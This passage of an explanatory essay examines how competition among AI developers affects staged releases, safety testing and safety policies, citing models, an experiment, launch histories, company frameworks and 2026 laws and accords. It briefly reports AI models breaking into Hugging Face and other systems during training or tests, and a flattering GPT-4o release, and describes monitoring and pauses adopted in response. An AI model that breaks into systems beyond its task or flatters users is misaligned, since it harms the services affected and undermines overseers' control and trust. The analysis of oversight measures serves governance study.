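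The figure of 24 weeks is only illustrative, because Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on the cost of delay and estimated the models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts. They leave competition between developers to future work. A rival could make a shorter restriction the best choice by releasing a comparable model or by making each week of delay more expensive.

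### What firms can see

Firms can see a rival's public launch, but they usually cannot see its internal models or test results. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals learn of each other's progress only after a long delay, because a firm can race in secret and build a lasting lead. If safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development, a year of undetected racing gives a firm a lead of six months' development at top speed. They suggest that outside evaluators could report on internal models before release.

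This result differs from the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge raises the danger, because their teams choose a safety level only once and so can't respond to a rival's carelessness. When firms compete repeatedly, a firm that sees what its rival does can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation can keep both firms cautious.

A safety warning can also reveal a developer's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a rival that hears about a dangerous capability and may infer that the sender is ahead, then speed up its own research. Developers with the most to lose from a rival's acceleration therefore warn less often. Over part of the model's range, doubling the reward for warnings doubles both their number and the chance that each one prompts the rival to accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. Warnings still reduce the overall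 risk of an accident if developers issue them only to prevent one.

### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Players competed in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice had a higher immediate payoff and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. It also increased the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

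The planned comparisons found no significant effects. People chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis found that an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would make one in the next round.

The evidence about the effect of falling behind is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The players also risked only their own rewards, so the experiment does not show how firms treat harm to outsiders.

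### Liability, reputation and agreements

The risk of losing its reputation deters a firm only if buyers can recognise an unsafe product. Askell and her co-authors doubt that they can, because even experts struggle to assess complex AI systems. Buyers can wait for failures to appear, but they are exposed until then. A firm can also misjudge its own product. If k is really 4 but the firm believes it is 2, it will skip the stages and regret it later.

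Liability can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth 10 launches a product with a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the firm's expected loss is only 0.1, because it would go bankrupt after paying 10. Liability therefore works best for frequent, moderate harms that victims can trace to the product, and worst for the rare catastrophes that cause the most concern.

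Governments can also penalise unsafe launches or subsidise safe ones. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes earlier modelling in which both approaches reduced risk under some conditions, but only penalties could lead to overregulation. In the two-firm example with k = 1, a penalty above 2 would make both firms stage their releases, so neither would have to pay it. For the same result, a subsidy would have to exceed 2 per firm, or 4 in total, at every launch.

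A rule that required both firms to stage would raise their earnings from 5 − k to 5. This gives companies a selfish reason to support regulation that binds their rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita points out. An informal agreement would be harder to maintain, because each firm would still gain by breaking it. It might also conflict with antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from colluding at customers' expense.

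Askell and her co-authors compare two American industry schemes, the nuclear industry's inspection body and the chemical industry's safety programme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. But an AI company may be able to avoid national rules by moving abroad.

### Predictions to compare with real launches

The table gives one prediction from each of the main models and an observation that would count against it.

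| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm example | Firms stage more launches when they must pay for more of the harm | Greater liability makes no difference |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions than one far ahead | Leaders skip stages equally often in both positions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | New competitors lead existing firms to shift resources from safety to speed | Safety's share of resources stays the same |
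| Fudenberg and Koh | Restraint lasts longer when rivals can see internal progress | Restraint lasts equally long in secret |
| Landolt and colleagues | Developers restrict a model for longer when it would help attackers more | The length of restrictions is unrelated to this danger |
| Ding | Rivals speed up after warnings that suggest a developer is ahead | Rivals keep to their earlier plans |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A firm is more likely to skip a stage after its rival does | Firms keep their planned stages |

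The models differ on which firms are most likely to take risks. Armstrong and his co-authors expect a leader to take more risks when its rival is close, while the experiment tentatively suggests that firms that have fallen behind will take more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Comparing leaders and followers at similar launches would help show which pattern applies to AI companies.

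Two firms may shorten their previews at the same time because both have better safeguards, so the timing alone does not show that competition was responsible. The best evidence would be a plan that a firm wrote before its rival's announcement. If the firm had planned a four-week preview and, after the rival launched, cut it to one week without any new safety results, competition would be the most likely reason. A preview that ran the full four weeks would be weaker evidence that competition had no effect, because the firm might already have shortened its plan when it expected the rival to launch.

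## The record of competitive pressure on AI launches

AI companies seldom publish the launch plans that would best show whether a rival's move shortened a preview. The evidence comes from company documents, named critics and anonymous sources quoted in newspapers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own haste, so an admission in its documents is the strongest evidence. Named critics risk their reputations on what they say, though many left their companies after a dispute. Anonymous sources can describe things they wouldn't say openly, but readers can't judge their motives.

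### The chatbot launches of early 2023

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. In April, the New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product often wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. He also wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry about things Microsoft could fix later.

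Schillace's email is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because a named executive gave competition as a reason for accepting faults at launch. Microsoft still released the chatbot in stages, starting with a waitlist. But competition may have made the company less inclined to look for problems before that release, since testers in India had already complained of hostile replies.

The same newspaper reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of those debates. Bard opened through a waitlist in the United States and Britain on 21 March, six weeks after Microsoft's launch. If both accounts are right, the limited release was a compromise between reviewers who wanted to stop the launch and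 managers who did not want to delay it.

Rushing also hurt Google. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, after an advertisement for Bard made a false claim about a space telescope. But investors may have feared that Google was falling behind as much as they disliked the error, in which case the loss was also a penalty for being slow.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

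OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The employees who described this were anonymous. One of them said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but that this was not a good way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

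In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a further reduction in testing time. Eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from one of the testers.

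Eight sources make the basic claim credible, but the comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, but it spent the months between improving the model as well as testing it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

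OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy published a few days later, gives this reply some support. Every model it covers goes through automated tests. More expensive work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to find dangerous abilities, happens when an internal safety group asks for it. Computers can run the automated tests in days but can't do much to speed up a study in which people attempt laboratory tasks, so a deadline of a few days would rule out some of the most informative tests.

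Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, is the best-known critic to speak under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* connects this complaint to the shorter tests. But Leike was describing the company's general priorities, and his statement does not show that pressure from a rival changed the date of any particular launch.

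The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Late safety reports and faster releases

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they launch a major model. Several of these reports were late or missing in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published the card because the release was "experimental". Google was thus citing an early release stage as its reason for delaying a safety document, even though it had offered the model to all users of its Gemini app within days.

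OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. When a company launches a model without such a report, outsiders can't tell at the time whether it skipped the tests or ran them and kept the results to itself.

The interval between models has also shortened. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 just 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. By late November 2026 it had reached Mythos 5.2, its fourth restricted model in under eight months. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

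At this pace, each stage takes up a larger share of the time a model is its company's best. If that time is only 63 days, a 13-day preview takes up a fifth of it, and a six-month test would last almost three times as long. But frequent releases can also mean smaller steps. A company that releases four modest improvements in a year learns something from each before the next, much as OpenAI did with the four sizes of GPT-2.

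Launch dates alone can't show how long a company tested each model, because several teams can work on different models at once. To measure that, researchers would need to know when training ended, when testers first got the final version and when the public did, but companies rarely publish all three dates.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also contains a rule about competitors. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

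If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it announced the framework, "we may adjust our requirements". The wording in the framework itself is broader, because it also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area only if all of the following hold:

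- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is reasonable for skilled criminals, who will switch to the unprotected model, but less convincing for people who would misuse a familiar product and wouldn't bother to find and run an obscure one.

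The clause is about safeguards and does not mention previews. But a company can finish weaker safeguards sooner, so it could launch earlier. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. The condition about staying ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%, and 49 times as many dangerous requests would then succeed. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

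Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a more basic objection, that the policy isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about the level of assurance it requires. Outsiders who don't know how strong the safeguards had to be will struggle to notice when OpenAI lowers the requirement. The promise of a public acknowledgement is therefore the most useful condition, because people can check whether OpenAI has made one.

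The situation the clause describes probably now exists in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, matched Claude Mythos 5 on British hacking tests in November 2026 and did not refuse any of them.

The framework also lists giving access only to trusted users as one possible safeguard. It calls for a new assessment when OpenAI changes the conditions of a release so much that the previous assessment no longer applies, for example by publishing the model's weights. This provides a check between some stages of a release, but the framework sets no minimum length for any stage.

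### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require particular safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if they were not ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, partly because of competitors. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

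Anthropic weakened a safety rule because of competition that it expected. This is the strongest evidence that rivalry has weakened such a rule, since it comes from the company itself, but it does not show that rivalry changed a launch. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the danger that a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, and says this situation "has not yet arisen".

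The current policy ties some promises to what rivals do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
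| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safety measures. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The model by Armstrong et al. predicts that a leader will take risks in this situation.

The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has helped to double the usual pace of AI progress. A model that is dangerous only because it can hack would not meet that definition.

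Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. Its critics reply that a promise means little if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless.

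The critics are right that a commitment to go slowly can persuade rivals to slow down only if they believe it, and that Anthropic's reversal makes the next such commitment harder to believe. Anthropic's argument does not address this. But the old pledge might have failed anyway if rivals had taken it as an opportunity to overtake Anthropic.

The new policy makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months instead of with each launch, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

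### Companies that held back anyway

Six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although it expected rivals to build similar models. In that case, a weaker written rule did not lead to a less cautious launch. OpenAI had also postponed its open-weight models twice in 2025 while Chinese developers were publishing theirs.

OpenAI gave the clearest example of slowing down in August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face in an incident that also reached four other services. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

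OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training and testing. Safety staff who receive a high-priority alert are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitored work used about 20% more computing power as a result, and said that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Work on products for customers continued, so the pause was narrower than the headline suggests. It followed a public embarrassment, the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in alone. The company had separate evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical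 level in cybersecurity.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models met the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI apparently had a model this capable before it had finished the rules it planned to write for one.

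The pause shows that a leading company will accept some delay while rivals keep working, at least after a serious incident. It doesn't show how long a company would wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, which suggests he saw limits to what one company could do alone.

### Commercial reasons to limit access

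Running a large model takes scarce and expensive processors, and a company without enough of them has to limit access whether or not it is worried about safety. A restricted launch is therefore not always a sacrifice. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of processors, so it offered the model to its highest-paying individual subscribers first and to the next group a week later. From the outside, this looked much like a release staged for safety.

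Competition can lengthen a restriction as well as shorten it, because limiting access can help a developer compete. Limits can create publicity, as they did for DALL·E 2 and Mythos Preview. A company can also offer early access to its most valuable customers. And when fewer people can use a developer's best model, competitors have fewer of its answers to copy in training their own.

Suppose a company has enough processors to serve 100,000 people now and everyone in two months. A one-month safety preview limited to 100,000 people doesn't reduce its number of users, because it couldn't have served more anyway. Its caution is tested when the new processors arrive and the safety team wants another month. A preview with a commercial motive is no less protective while it lasts, but it is likely to end when the commercial reason does.

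Who gets access first can help show why a company limited a release. A company that is short of processors should favour the customers who pay most per request, while one that fears misuse should favour people whose identity and purpose it can check, even if they pay nothing. Anthropic promised Glasswing participants free use of its model, which fits the safety explanation better, though gaining famous partners and future customers may have been worth the cost.

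### Competition or optimism

A firm may skip a release stage because it fears a rival or because it believes the product is safe. A rule that binds all firms equally helps with fear of rivals. If the firm is wrong about safety, the remedy is better tests and people with the power to insist on them.

| Decision | Type of evidence | Sign of competition | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, 2023 | Named executives | Nadella's remark and Schillace's email | The man in charge said he had seen no complaints of this type |
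| Bard, 2023 | Press report and company reply | Launch six weeks after Microsoft's | Managers thought a limited experiment was safe enough |
| One week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous staff and company reply | Launch the day before Google's conference | OpenAI expected the model to pass |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Eight anonymous sources and company reply | Reports of pressure to keep up | Automated tests take less time |
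| End of Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Company text | Anthropic names competitors as the reason | Anthropic also cites a lack of regulation |

Competition is the better explanation when people inside the company had already warned of the problem, as Google's reviewers did. Optimism fits better when the company had time to find a fault and still missed it. Google tested AI Overviews on volunteers for a year, so haste is unlikely to explain why it missed the system's tendency to repeat jokes as advice. OpenAI attributed its 2025 release of the flattering version of GPT-4o to too much trust in users' ratings.

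The two causes also reinforce each other. A manager facing a launch deadline has a reason to believe good test results and question bad ones. A company that plans a launch party before the test results arrive may be confident in the model, or its staff may feel unable to move the date. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without seeing the plan and the messages around it.

Optimism can cause unsafe launches even if developers don't care about beating one another. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each tests carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases a dangerous model. The first to launch will often be the one that most underestimated the danger. Adding developers therefore increases the danger. Asking them to be less competitive would not fix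 this, but sharing test results would, because the other four could tell the fifth what it had missed.

### Rules meant to change the incentives

A rule that binds every serious competitor can reduce the pressure to skip a stage, as a large enough penalty would in the two-firm example.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing staged release directly, but it lists staged access as one possible safeguard and does not require it for every launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

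California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. This rules out launching first and reporting weeks later. But the law does not require a preview, so a developer could publish its report and open the model to everyone on the same day. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws are probably stronger deterrents.

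These laws have had some effect on what companies write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had moved out of its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. The law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to keep a formal account of a risk it had dropped from its main voluntary policy. None of this shows that a company has lengthened a preview or delayed a launch because of either law.

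After its own break-in, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so a legal duty would reduce the advantage of rivals that don't. The proposal could both improve safety and serve OpenAI's interests.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord relies on promises and, despite its name, covers AI generally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should also stop models from breaking into systems by accident, as several had done during tests.

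The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to the dates below. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Deadline | What each of the six companies has agreed to do |
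|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

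None of these commitments sets a minimum preview period, limits the number of early users or requires a company to fix the problems those users find before admitting more. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still launch its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In the Accord's favor, six competitors have accepted the same dates and agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which reduces each one's fear of being the only careful firm. This could help staged release if the shared standards came to include a minimum period of outside testing. It would help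 more if the auditor could delay a launch, but none of the four layers provides that power.
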